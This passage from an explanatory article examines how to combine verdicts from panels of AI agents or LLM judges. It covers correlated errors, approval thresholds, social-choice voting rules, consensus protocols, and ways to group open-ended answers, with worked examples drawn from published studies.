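Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 came from the third of the sample with the most human disagreement, and on 22 of them fewer than half the annotators had chosen the "correct" label. On average, 35.3% of annotators agreed with the panel's wrong answer. The predicted 94% is a doubtful target for items like these, so the correlation probably reduced accuracy by less than the 22-point gap.

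The finding that the judges are redundant holds up better. On the 179 clear items, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 effective votes. On RewardBench, which doesn't use these human labels, they were worth slightly fewer than two. Kohli also compared the spread of the nine votes with the spread of the hundred human labels, without treating any label as correct. To match the human split, about 19% of the panel's votes would have to change on the items where people disagreed least, and about 35% on the items where they disagreed most. The judges tended to settle on one reading where people were divided.

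The human majority is therefore a reasonable standard for clear items. On ambiguous ones, it tests whether the panel shares the most common human reading. An operator who cares about the ambiguity itself would do better to keep the full list of votes, though a lopsided vote among these models doesn't mean people would agree.

### Agreement on the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied far more models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong, which is more relevant to plurality votes. On a leaderboard with 71 models, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if wrong answers were chosen at random. On another with 349 models, it was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance.

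Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even after controlling for company. Accurate models may have learned from the same sources and make the same few kinds of mistake. Errors in the answer key could also contribute, because accurate models would then give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

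Shared errors also distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others without an answer key, it gave credit for mistakes it shared, and so overrated models weaker than itself. Models also share errors in forecasting, where *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models.

### The limit for an infinite majority

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models. Each model voted four times to approve or reject each of 1,557 items. The items were claims presented with evidence, worked solutions to maths problems, short programs, and answers that were either true or popular misconceptions. Some of the solutions and programs contained planted errors.

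To work out what a very large panel could achieve, they treat each verdict as the result of a hidden score with two parts. One part is common to all the agents, such as how convincing a faulty program looks to language models in general. The other is private to each agent. The *latent correlation*, ρ, is the common part's share of the score's variance. In an infinitely large panel the private parts cancel out, so the common part alone decides the vote. If every agent is right with probability p > 1/2, the majority's error rate approaches

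Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function.

Open-weight models from different families had an average latent correlation of about 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. If each agent is 80% accurate and the correlation is 0.58, a majority vote of infinitely many agents would reduce the error rate only from 20% to about 13.5%. This limit is Φ(−Φ⁻¹(0.8)/√0.58) ≈ Φ(−1.105) ≈ 0.135. A majority vote of three independent agents with the same accuracy would have an error rate of 10.4%.

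The r in the formula for effective votes is the ordinary correlation between errors, not the latent correlation. At 80% accuracy, a latent correlation of 0.58 corresponds to an ordinary error correlation of about 0.35, close to what Kohli measured. The effective number of votes is then at most about 2.8. Using 0.58 as r would wrongly give a limit of 1.7.

The limit varies widely with the choice of models. Across the middle 90% of the correlations that Li and Hai measured between model families, a majority vote of infinitely many agents, each 80% accurate, would have an error rate between about 4% and 18%. This calculation assumes that the agents are equally accurate and that a single common factor links their errors. In panels drawn from the real votes, going from 3 models to 25 reduced the loss from errors by 21% in fact-checking, 13% in code review and 11% in the test of misconceptions,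 but increased it slightly in maths.

### How many approvals to require

A majority is only one possible threshold. A company with five reviewers could require anywhere from one to five approvals before merging a change. This is a *k-of-n* rule, where n is the number of agents and k, here, is the number of approvals required. The company will merge more bad changes if k is low and reject more good ones if k is high, so the best choice depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

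Li and Hai measure the loss as the share of good changes rejected plus κ times the share of bad changes accepted. The number κ combines how common bad changes are with how much they cost:

κ = (share of bad changes × cost of accepting one)/(share of good changes × cost of rejecting one).

If 20% of changes are bad, and merging a bad one does 16 times as much harm as rejecting a good one, then κ = (0.2 × 16)/(0.8 × 1) = 4. Suppose each of five independent reviewers approves 80% of good changes and 25% of bad ones.

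| Approvals required | Good changes rejected | Bad changes merged | Loss if κ = 1 | Loss if κ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0.7% | 36.7% | 0.37 | 1.48 |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 10.4% | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| 4 of 5 | 26.3% | 1.6% | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 5 of 5 | 67.2% | 0.1% | 0.67 | 0.68 |

A simple majority is best when κ is 1, but at κ = 4 the company should require four approvals. Raising κ never lowers the best threshold, whatever the correlations.

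Correlation makes strict rules less protective than they look. In the table, five independent reviewers unanimously approve only 0.1% of bad changes. With a latent correlation of 0.6, the figure rises to about 5%, because a change that fools one reviewer is more likely to fool the others. A unanimous vote can even be weaker evidence than a nearly unanimous one. If agents are more strongly correlated on bad items than on good ones, complete agreement may mean that they have all made the same mistake. Li and Hai give an example in which nine approvals out of nine are less reassuring than eight.

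They then tested thresholds on real votes, using half the items to estimate the agents' accuracies and correlations and the other half to measure the results. On a scaled measure, majority voting had an average loss of 60.25. Choosing the threshold by cost, while assuming the agents were independent, reduced the loss to 52.50. Taking the correlations into account reduced it further, to 50.77. About 82% of the total improvement came from considering the costs, and only 18% from modelling the correlations.

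The exact split partly reflects the design of the test, which gave equal weight to five values of κ from ¼ to 4. A majority vote is a poor choice at the extremes of that range, and a company whose two mistakes are about equally serious would gain less from moving the threshold. It still makes sense to start with error rates and how serious each mistake is, because an operator can estimate these much more easily than a full table of correlations.

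### A vote that lost to its best member and one that didn't

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, late 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905, while a majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843.

*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (Liu, Wang and Shi, 2026) used recordings of city council meetings to classify each speaker as an official or a member of the public. It tested three methods on 1,761 speakers, all with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first gave the model a fixed set of labelled example clips and was right 84.7% of the time. The second took its examples from people who spoke at around the same time in the same meeting, and was right 86.7% of the time. In the third, the model was given clips of three consecutive speakers and classified the middle one, with 85.2% accuracy.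 A majority vote of the three methods was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any of them alone.

Manrique and colleagues blame correlated errors for the failure of their vote. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The errors were clearly correlated, since 15 independent models with the group's average accuracy of 0.746 would have produced a correct majority about 98% of the time.

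But correlation doesn't explain the difference between the two studies. Liu and colleagues' error counts imply a correlation of about 0.5 between their methods, higher than in Kohli's panel, so the three methods amount to only about 1.5 effective votes. All three were wrong about nearly 120 speakers, compared with about five expected if their errors were independent.

The main difference is the spread in accuracy. The council methods were within two percentage points of one another, whereas the legal models ranged from 0.577 to 0.905. A vote beats its best member when the other members correct more of that member's errors than they introduce. In the council study, the vote corrected about 55 of the best method's errors and introduced about 38. On the legal questions, the best model made 29 errors and the vote made 48, so the weaker models introduced 19 more errors than they corrected.

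The council vote's lead over the best single method was not statistically significant (p = 0.097), though its lead over each of the others was. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the legal questions, and Manrique and colleagues conclude from this that the group as a whole knows the answers. The figure is very weak evidence of what the models know, because if 15 agents guessed blindly among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of questions.

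The council study also shows that different thresholds suit different purposes. Requiring both the fixed-example method and the three-speaker method to label someone a member of the public made that label correct 93.0% of the time, but missed more than a third of the public speakers. Accepting the label from either of the two better methods identified 85.4% of them, but produced more false labels.

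### Ways to reduce the correlation

There is only weak evidence that using models from different companies makes their errors less correlated. In Kohli's panel, models from the same family had error correlations of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different families. The three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families reduced the effective number of votes to 1.93. Li and Hai found no reliable difference between same-family and cross-family pairs once they allowed for how capable the models were. Kim and colleagues found that sharing a company increases agreement on errors, but by only two to seven percentage points. An experiment with AI traders suggests that preference training, which tunes models towards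 answers that people rate highly, may be one cause of correlated errors across companies.

The choice of models still matters, even if the brand is a poor guide. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout had an error correlation of 0.161, so together they were worth 1.72 votes, compared with 1.25 for Gemini and Claude. An operator can look directly for pairs with low error correlation, but should also check accuracy, because weak models make more mistakes and so often make unusual ones.

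Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, is easy but does little to make errors less correlated. When Kohli raised it from 0 to 0.5, the effective number of votes went from 2.18 to 2.17. Li and Hai sampled each model three times at 0.7 and found that the samples were nearly identical, with a median latent correlation of 1.00. A vote among them barely reduced the loss. These were one-word verdicts, however. When five of the models reasoned first, the correlation between repeated samples on a fact-checking task fell to about 0.80, so a vote could correct more errors.

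Randomness can also raise the effective number of votes without adding any information. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time, and each of nine copies has its yes/no vote flipped at random 20% of the time. The flips reduce the error correlation from 1 to 0.26 and raise the effective number of votes from 1 to 2.9, but the majority's accuracy falls from 80% to 78.8%.

Giving agents different evidence seems more promising than using different models. The council methods all used the same model, yet 24% to 30% of each method's errors were ones that neither of the others made. In code review, one agent might read the change, another run the program, and a third check how other parts of the software use the altered function. All three could then vote on whether the change is safe, each with different reasons to be right or wrong. Liu and colleagues didn't test different inputs against different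 models, so we can't tell from their study which gives the larger gain. Their methods also weren't fully separate, because the one that played three speakers received labels from another.

The effect of assigning roles is harder to assess. Personas helped in Choi and colleagues' debates on medical questions, but Kohli, who didn't test personas, found that rewording the prompt changed almost nothing. Telling one agent to act as a security expert and another as a database expert may draw their attention to different parts of a change. But if the roles lead them to answer different questions, their verdicts no longer belong in the same vote. A role probably helps most when the agent also gets new information, such as a security scan or a query log.

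Asking models for written reasoning has had mixed results. In Kohli's panel, it raised the average error correlation to 0.456 and lowered the majority's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. Li and Hai found lower correlations on bad items when eleven open-weight models reasoned first, though the drop in maths was within the margin of error. They found no clear change in the eight commercial models on the two tasks where they could measure it.

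An operator can test any of these remedies on a modest sample, because Kohli's estimate of the effective number of votes settled after 200 to 300 labelled items. The same measurements show when to stop adding judges. Five of the nine judges provided an average of 1.96 effective votes, and the last four added only 0.22.

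## Voting rules for three or more answers

A single vote shows an agent's full ranking of two options, but leaves out most of its ranking of three or more. An operator can ask for full rankings instead, but then has to choose among voting rules that may produce different winners.

Suppose nine agents rank three possible fixes for the expired-password bug:

| Agents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
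| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | C | B | A |
| 2 | B | C | A |

### Five rules, three winners

Plurality picks A, which has four first places to C's three and B's two. Five of the nine agents rank A last.

*Instant-runoff voting* removes the option with the fewest first places, transfers each of its ballots to that ballot's highest-ranked remaining option, and repeats. Here it removes B first and transfers both of B's ballots to C, which then beats A by five to four.

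The *Borda count* gives each option points based on its position in each ranking. With m options, first place earns m − 1 points, second place m − 2, and last place 0. B wins with 4 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 11 points, while A gets 4 × 2 = 8 and C gets 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8.

*Copeland's method* gives an option one point for each head-to-head majority vote it wins. B beats A by five to four and C by six to three, so it has two points. C has one point for beating A, and A has none. B is therefore the *Condorcet winner*, the option that beats every other option head to head. With these rankings, plurality picks A, which loses both of its head-to-head votes, and instant-runoff voting eliminates B first.

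*Approval voting* asks each agent for all the options it finds acceptable and picks the one with the most approvals. The same rankings can produce different winners, depending on how many options each agent approves. A wins if every agent approves only its favourite, and B wins with nine approvals if every agent approves its top two. C wins if the two agents that put B first also approve C and the rest approve only their favourites.

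All of this assumes that the agents rank the answers sincerely. Under instant-runoff voting, the four agents that favour A end up with C, their last choice, but they could have got B by ranking it first. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) presents language models with this kind of opportunity.

### Majority cycles

Some profiles have no Condorcet winner. Suppose three agents report A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, which is called a *majority cycle*. Whichever fix the company picks, two of its three agents prefer the same other fix. Plurality, Borda and Copeland all give a three-way tie.

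Three agents can rank three options in 216 ways, and 12 of these produce a cycle. If every ranking is equally likely, the chance of a cycle is 5.6%. It is 7.8% for nine agents and approaches 8.8% as the group grows. The number of options matters much more. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that with random rankings, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100% as the number of options increases. But many of these cycles involve only losing options, so they don't matter to an operator who wants a single answer.

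Agents answering a question of fact probably won't rank the answers at random. If each of three agents reports the true order half the time and a random order otherwise, the chance of a cycle falls to 2.8%. If all the agents submit the same ranking, a cycle is impossible.

There seems to be no published count of cycles in rankings submitted by AI agents. The nearest evidence concerns rankings of AI systems. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) used 33,000 conversations in which people compared 20 chatbots two at a time, and found a cycle among three of the weaker ones. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a contest in which one entry came sixth under Copeland's method but tied for first under *ranked pairs*, a rule that accepts majorities from largest to smallest and skips any that would complete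 a cycle. On the same ballots, these two rules can produce different orders only if there is a cycle or a tie. An operator who already collects full rankings can check for cycles with very little extra work.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that turn the agents' rankings into one collective ranking. With three or more options, no rule meets all five of these conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible profile.
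- Ordering: the result is a complete ranking without cycles, though it may contain ties.
- Weak Pareto: if every agent ranks A above B, so does the result.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of A and B depends only on how each agent orders A and B.
- Non-dictatorship: no single agent always gets its way, whatever the others report.

The conditions conflict, for example, when three agents use a rule that treats all agents alike and all options alike. If the agents split two to one over a pair, independence means that the result for that pair can depend only on the split, so the rule must follow the majority, follow the minority or declare a tie. Following the majority produces a cycle from the profile in the previous section, and following the minority reverses that cycle. Declaring a tie fails on a different profile, in which two agents report A>B>C and one reports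 C>A>B. All three rank A above B, so the result must too. But the agents split two to one over A and C and over B and C, so the rule ties C with both A and B, which is impossible if A is above B. Arrow proved that among rules that treat agents unequally, only dictatorships avoid the conflict.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theorem also applies to rankings of hypotheses by how believable they are. But conditions that seem fair for resolving conflicts of interest may be poorly suited to finding the truth.

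Universal domain matters when the options are unrelated, such as four suspected causes of a crash, but it matters less when they lie on a scale. If agents estimate how many users the bug affected and rank 100, 1,000 and 10,000 by closeness to their estimates, none will put 1,000 last. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority cycles can't occur with such rankings, and that with an odd number of agents, the favourite of the median agent is the Condorcet winner. The nine rankings of A, B and C also fit this pattern, with B in the middle.

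Ordering is a reasonable requirement for factual questions, because a true ranking of the suspects from most to least likely contains no cycles. But an operator who needs only the top answer does not need most of the ranking. Relaxing the requirement only to allow inconsistent ties helps little, because Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that any such rule that meets the other conditions gives each member of a fixed group of agents a veto.

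Weak Pareto can fail on questions of fact, even though it seems the hardest condition to reject. Suppose new releases cause four times as many crashes as database faults, and three agents each find a separate piece of evidence that is twice as likely if the database is to blame. Each agent still considers the release twice as likely to be the cause, so all three rank it first. Together, the three pieces of evidence favour the database by eight to one, which outweighs the initial four to one and makes the database twice as likely to be the cause. The unanimous ranking is therefore wrong, and no rule that uses only rankings can detect the error.

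Independence is the condition with the weakest justification. When voters' interests conflict, it stops anyone from swaying the choice between A and B by manipulating a third option that has no chance of winning. But on a factual question, a judgement about C may be evidence about A and B, so a rule that ignores it wastes information.

Non-dictatorship is also optional when the question is factual. In the earlier group with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, the best rule always copied the 90% agent. An operator may still want a vote in case the best agent malfunctions.

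### Rankings as evidence of a true order

Condorcet's view of votes as evidence of a correct answer can be extended to rankings. Suppose there is a true order of the options, and that an agent orders any given pair correctly with probability p > 1/2, independently of its other judgements and of the other agents. If a proposed order agrees with the agents' pairwise judgements a times and disagrees d times, then the likelihood of the profile is proportional to

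pᵃ(1 − p)ᵈ.

The most likely order is therefore the one with the fewest disagreements. Choosing this order is the *Kemeny rule*, which the mathematician John Kemeny proposed in 1959. Peyton Young showed in 1988 that the rule follows from Condorcet's model.

The nine agents make 27 pairwise judgements, three each. The order B>C>A agrees with 16 of them, B>A>C with 15, A>B>C with 14, C>B>A with 13, C>A>B with 12 and A>C>B with 11. The Kemeny rule picks B>C>A because it agrees with the most judgements. If p is 0.6, each extra agreement multiplies an order's likelihood by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Assuming all six orders were equally likely beforehand, B has a 61% probability of being the best fix, A has 21% and C has 18%. Young also pointed out that the option ranked first in the most likely order isn't always the one most likely to be best. When p is close to one half, the Borda winner is the option most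 likely to be best.

The Kemeny rule breaks cycles in a principled way. Suppose three agents report A>B>C, four report B>C>A, and two report C>A>B. Majorities prefer A to B by five to four, B to C by seven to two, and C to A by six to three. The rule picks B>C>A, overruling the narrowest majority. B finishes above A although most agents prefer A, because the larger majorities for B over C and for C over A are indirect evidence for B over A. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, but that seems right for a question of fact.

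Three options have only six possible orders, but ten have 3.6 million, and the Kemeny rule becomes hard to compute for long lists. The model's assumptions are a bigger worry. It treats a near tie and an obvious difference as equally easy to judge, and it counts nine correlated agents as nine independent ones. The 61% above would therefore be too high for most panels of language models.

Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, object that there may be no true order when people legitimately disagree. They propose choosing the most consistent rule. Their method splits the agents at random into two groups, applies each candidate rule to both, and keeps the rule whose two results differ least on average. In their tests on data from known statistical models, the method picked the maximum-likelihood rule. However, a consistent result can still be wrong. If all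 the agents are copies with the same blind spot, the two groups will always agree, whichever rule the operator uses.

### What scores and probabilities add

A ranking doesn't show how far apart the options are. Suppose two agents each give cause X a probability of 51% and cause Y 49%, while a third gives X 1% and Y 99%. A majority ranks X first, but the average probability is 34% for X and 66% for Y.

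Ordering the options by average probability also avoids Arrow's impossibility. It satisfies the counterparts of all five conditions because probabilities carry information that rankings leave out. But Amartya Sen showed that the impossibility returns if each agent uses its own scale. A probability of 70% means the same thing from different agents only if the agents that report it are right about 70% of the time.

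Zhao and colleagues compared *range voting*, which adds up numerical ratings of the options, with rules that combine rankings. Range voting beat every ranked rule on all three of their benchmarks by at least 0.4 points when the model was Llama-3-70B, but lost to all of them on each benchmark by 5 to 19 points when it was Mistral-7B. The extra detail in scores helps only if the model can produce meaningful ones, which an operator can check on questions with known answers.

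### Near-duplicate answers

Suppose five of nine agents blame a crash on the cache and four blame the database. If the list of options contains two wordings of the cache explanation, the five may split three to two, and the database then wins under plurality voting with four votes. Agents that write their own answers can easily create such duplicates.

Instant-runoff voting handles this case well. It removes the less popular cache wording and transfers its two ballots to the other, which wins by five to four. Copeland's method also works, since both wordings beat the database explanation head to head. Approval voting works if agents approve both wordings of the explanation they believe.

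Under the Borda count, duplicates can instead help the side that has them. Suppose the cache explanation has one wording and the database explanation has two, and every agent ranks the second database wording just below the first. The cache gets 5 × 2 = 10 points, and the first database wording gets 5 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 13. The database wins, even though five of the nine agents rank the cache first.

The economist Nicolaus Tideman called such options clones, and in 1987 proposed ranked pairs as a rule that they can't distort. Instant-runoff voting has the same property, but clones can change the result of Copeland's method when there is a majority cycle. Merging the duplicates before the vote would protect any rule, but somebody has to decide when two texts give the same answer.

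### Do ranked ballots help in practice?

The choice of ranked voting rule made little difference in Zhao and colleagues' 2024 experiments. For each of eight models, ten agents running that model ranked the answers to multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks. The six rules that used only these rankings, including plurality, Borda, instant-runoff voting and ranked pairs, differed by at most 2.3 percentage points for any model and benchmark. With GPT-4 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, plurality scored 82.5% and the other five 81.9%, compared with 75.6% for one randomly chosen agent's ranking.

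This isn't surprising for repeated runs of one model. If more than half the agents put the same answer first, plurality, instant-runoff voting, Copeland, ranked pairs and the Kemeny rule all pick it. They can disagree only when no answer has a majority of first choices, as was the case among the nine agents above.

The rules differed more in their robustness and in how they ranked wrong answers. When Zhao and colleagues replaced some of the ten agents with ones that voted at random, most rules lost little accuracy until about four had been replaced, and plurality was among the most robust. A "dictator" that read the other agents' ballots before deciding did worst. Borda and ranked pairs were better than plurality at putting wrong answers near the bottom, which is useful if the operator wants a shortlist.

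Rankings may help more when they come from a separate judge. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) compared ways of choosing among the same eight candidate answers. The judge's top-ranked answer was right 69.0% of the time, 5.2 percentage points more than the majority vote. The judge's advantage came from questions where most candidates were wrong. Where most were right, the majority vote did better on 17.6% of questions and the judge on 8.7%. Rules that used both the judge's ranking and the number of candidates giving each answer were right almost 71% of the time.

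### Voting against consensus

Instead of voting, agents can follow a *consensus protocol*, in which they revise their answers until a set share of them agree on one. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared three such protocols with four voting rules. Each group had three agents, which ran the same Llama 3 model (with either 8 or 70 billion parameters) and played different experts.

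The consensus protocols required agreement from more than half the agents, more than 66%, or all of them. In the voting protocols, the agents held three rounds of discussion and then voted on their final answers. Simple voting chose the answer with the most votes, and ranked voting added up each answer's positions in the agents' rankings, as in a Borda count. Cumulative voting let agents divide points among the answers, and approval voting let them support as many as they liked. A tie led to another round, up to five.

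The table shows the averages for each family, excluding approval voting, as Kaesberg and colleagues do. "One agent" means a single agent that reasons step by step without discussion. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except on SQuAD 2.0, which uses F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer.

| Task | 8B: one agent | 8B: voting | 8B: consensus | 70B: one agent | 70B: voting | 70B: consensus |
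|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 | 75.5 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 | 60.8 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| GPQA (expert science) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 | 68.0 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step yes/no questions) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 | 78.2 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
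| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 | 66.8 | 59.6 | 60.9 |

The paper's main conclusion is that voting suits reasoning tasks and consensus suits knowledge tasks. With the 8B model, voting led by an average of 13.2 points on the three reasoning tasks, and consensus led by an average of 2.8 points on the three knowledge tasks. But voting's lead varied widely across the reasoning tasks: it was 26.4 points on MuSR, 13.1 on SQuAD and only 0.2 on StrategyQA.

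The MuSR lead probably has little to do with voting. Kaesberg and colleagues remark that the 8B model failed to follow the prompt on MuSR under consensus, but the 70B model didn't. With the 70B model, consensus is 1.3 points ahead on MuSR, while the SQuAD gap persists at 13.5 points. In the 8B results, voting did better on questions whose answer was in the text, and consensus was better at recognising unanswerable ones. This looks more like a difference on one type of task than a general advantage in reasoning.

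The knowledge results are also weaker than they look. With the 70B model, consensus leads by an average of only 0.7 points, and voting is ahead on MMLU. Two agents out of three make up 66.7%, so the "more than half" and "more than 66%" protocols should both require two agents to agree. Their scores still differed by up to 3.9 points, which gives a measure of the noise in the study.

Discussion length differed along with the decision rule. Voting groups talked for 3.38 rounds on average and consensus groups for 1.42. In a separate test on StrategyQA, longer discussions slightly lowered the accuracy of simple voting, and adding agents slightly raised it. Having every agent draft an answer before reading the others raised scores by an average of 3.3 points. Showing agents only one another's answers from the previous round, with no other messages, raised the voting protocols' scores by 7.4 points.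 Asking an agent to challenge the final answer and replace it brought no improvement.

In tests on MMLU by Kaesberg and colleagues, approval voting failed to reach a decision in 59% of cases. They attribute this to agents being too agreeable and often approving every answer. An agent that approves everything has no more influence than one that abstains, and if all three agents do so, the vote is tied. But the published prompt lists each agent's answer as a separate option, apparently even if the answers match. Three agents that had all found the right answer could sensibly approve all three copies and produce a tie, so merging duplicates might have prevented many of the failures. There also seems to be a further problem, because the software should use the first agent's answer after a failed vote, yet approval voting with the 70B model scored only 50.2% on MMLU, far below the 75.5% of a single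 agent.

Two related publications don't provide independent support. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) reports similar conclusions, but it is the master's thesis that preceded the paper, and it appeared online only in July 2026. The thesis adds a set of maths problems and a protocol in which one agent acts as judge, and finds that voting and judging both suit logic-based tasks. *MALLM* (Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the software behind the experiments and repeats the paper's 8B averages.

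*L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate test on 264 yes/no questions about whether a statement follows from given articles of Japanese law. Three agents running the same model either discussed each question until they agreed or discussed it and then submitted ranked votes. With only two possible answers, a ranking contains no more information than a single vote. The single-agent column shows results for self-consistency with three samples.

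| Model | One agent | Consensus | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 90.0% | 88.6% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.7% | 88.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.0% | 87.2% | 89.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 73.1% | 64.5% | 68.5% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that consensus works better for large models, which can correct one another, and voting for small ones, which tend to adopt the first answer they see. The evidence is thin, because it comes from only two large and two small models, and the gaps of 2 to 4 points amount to between about 6 and 11 questions. Qwen3-30B-A3B also activates only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, so it isn't clearly larger than Qwen3-8B. On StrategyQA, the yes/no task in Kaesberg and colleagues' study, voting kept its small lead with the larger model.

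Sampling a single agent three times beat both protocols for the strongest and the weakest of the four models, so it is worth trying first, especially as it needs no discussion.

Voting shows an operator where the agents disagree, which is useful whichever method is more accurate. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests with mid-sized models, unanimous votes were right about 70% of the time. About a quarter of the votes were split, and those were right only 48% of the time. An operator could send the split cases to a person. Under a consensus protocol, the operator doesn't get this warning, because the agents keep talking until they agree.

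## Answers in the form of text, code or plans

Counting votes requires a way to tell when two agents have given the same answer. This is easy with labels but not with free text. If five agents each write a paragraph on why expired passwords still work, no two paragraphs will match word for word, so plurality voting ends in a five-way tie even if every agent has found the same fault. For this reason, *PoTRE* (2026) calls exact-match voting ill-defined for long professional answers. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (2026) describes the same problem with summaries and code.

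### Grouping answers by meaning

One solution is to sort the answers into groups with the same meaning and count the groups. Suppose five agents explain the password bug as follows:

1. The cache keeps old expiry dates.
2. The login service reads outdated expiry dates from its cache.
3. The expiry check uses local time instead of UTC.
4. The expiry check accepts passwords for one day too long.
5. The expiry check skips accounts that have no time zone.

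If we group the answers by fault, the cache wins with two votes and the other three answers get one each. If we group them by component, the expiry check wins by three to two. Grouping by component suits an operator who is deciding which part of the code to inspect, but grouping by fault is better for writing a fix, because answers 3, 4 and 5 call for different repairs.

Software often groups answers by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that similar texts get similar lists. The method in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) starts a group with the first ungrouped answer and adds every other ungrouped answer whose similarity to that first answer reaches a threshold. It repeats this until every answer has a group.

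Suppose the similarity is 0.92 between answers 1 and 2, 0.80 between 3 and 4, 0.78 between 3 and 5, 0.70 between 4 and 5, and 0.50 for every other pair. With a threshold of 0.85 the cache wins, and with 0.75 the expiry check wins. The result also depends on the order of the answers. If answer 4 comes before answer 3, it becomes the seed, and at 0.75 answer 5 is too different from it to join the group. The cache then ties with the group of answers 3 and 4, with two votes each.

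*Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) uses a method that merges the closest groups step by step and places the cut-off at the largest jump in distance between one merge and the next, so nobody has to set a threshold. If distance is one minus similarity, averaged between groups, the five answers merge at 0.08, 0.20, 0.26 and 0.50. The largest jump comes before the last merge, which leaves two groups, and the expiry check wins. The method picks this broad grouping without any information about what the operator needs.

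A language model can also do the grouping. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) gives a prompt for grouping two answers only if each implies the other. This tends to produce narrow groups. For example, answer 3 implies that the expiry check is faulty, but a faulty expiry check doesn't imply answer 3. The prompt also includes an instruction to ignore hedging, so a guess and a confident statement count as the same answer. This makes counting easier but discards any doubt the agents expressed.

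### Choosing the most central answer

Once a group has won, the operator needs a single text to represent it. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* uses the *medoid*, the member closest on average to the rest of its group. In the group of answers 3, 4 and 5, the medoid is answer 3, so the system would report a time-zone fault that only one agent proposed, although two agents proposed the cache fault.

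Another option is to skip the grouping and take the most central of all the answers. However, if four answers split evenly into two opposing camps and a fifth hedges between them, the hedge may be the most central even though no other agent supports it. Stray answers can also distort the result. *Semantic Voting* (2025) reports that this is a particular problem with weaker models, so its method keeps only the largest group before scoring each answer by its closeness to the consensus.

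Universal Self-Consistency, a 2023 method by Chen and colleagues, uses a language model to pick the answer most consistent with the others. The method needs no embeddings, but the operator can't easily tell what the model treats as consistent.

All of these methods reward resemblance, so, like majority voting, they fail when most agents make the same mistake.

### Grouping programs by behaviour

Two programs can look different and do the same thing, or differ by one character and behave differently. It therefore makes sense to group programs by what they do. The operator runs every program on the same inputs and puts those with identical outputs together. Suppose five agents each write a function that accepts or rejects a password:

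| Program | Expired yesterday | Expires today | Expires tomorrow | No expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reject | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 2 | Reject | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 3 | Reject | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| 4 | Reject | Accept | Accept | Crash |
| 5 | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |

Programs 1 and 2 form the largest group, so the operator can use either. This method requires test inputs but not the correct outputs. The choice of inputs determines how fine the groups are, much as the threshold does for text. If the operator tried only passwords that expired yesterday or expire tomorrow, programs 1 to 4 would all give the same outputs and fall into one group.

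An operator who knows some of the correct outputs can improve the result by discarding programs that get them wrong before counting. An expired password must fail, for example, which rules out program 5. AlphaCode, a system for programming contests that DeepMind described in 2022, used both steps. It discarded programs that failed the example tests in the contest problem, grouped the rest by their outputs on generated inputs, and submitted programs from the largest groups.

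### Voting on one another's drafts

Agents can also vote on finished drafts. Each agent writes a draft, reads all the drafts and votes for one or ranks them. Any of the usual voting rules can then pick a winner. Drafts that make the same point can split the vote, and if every agent votes for its own draft, plurality produces a tie.

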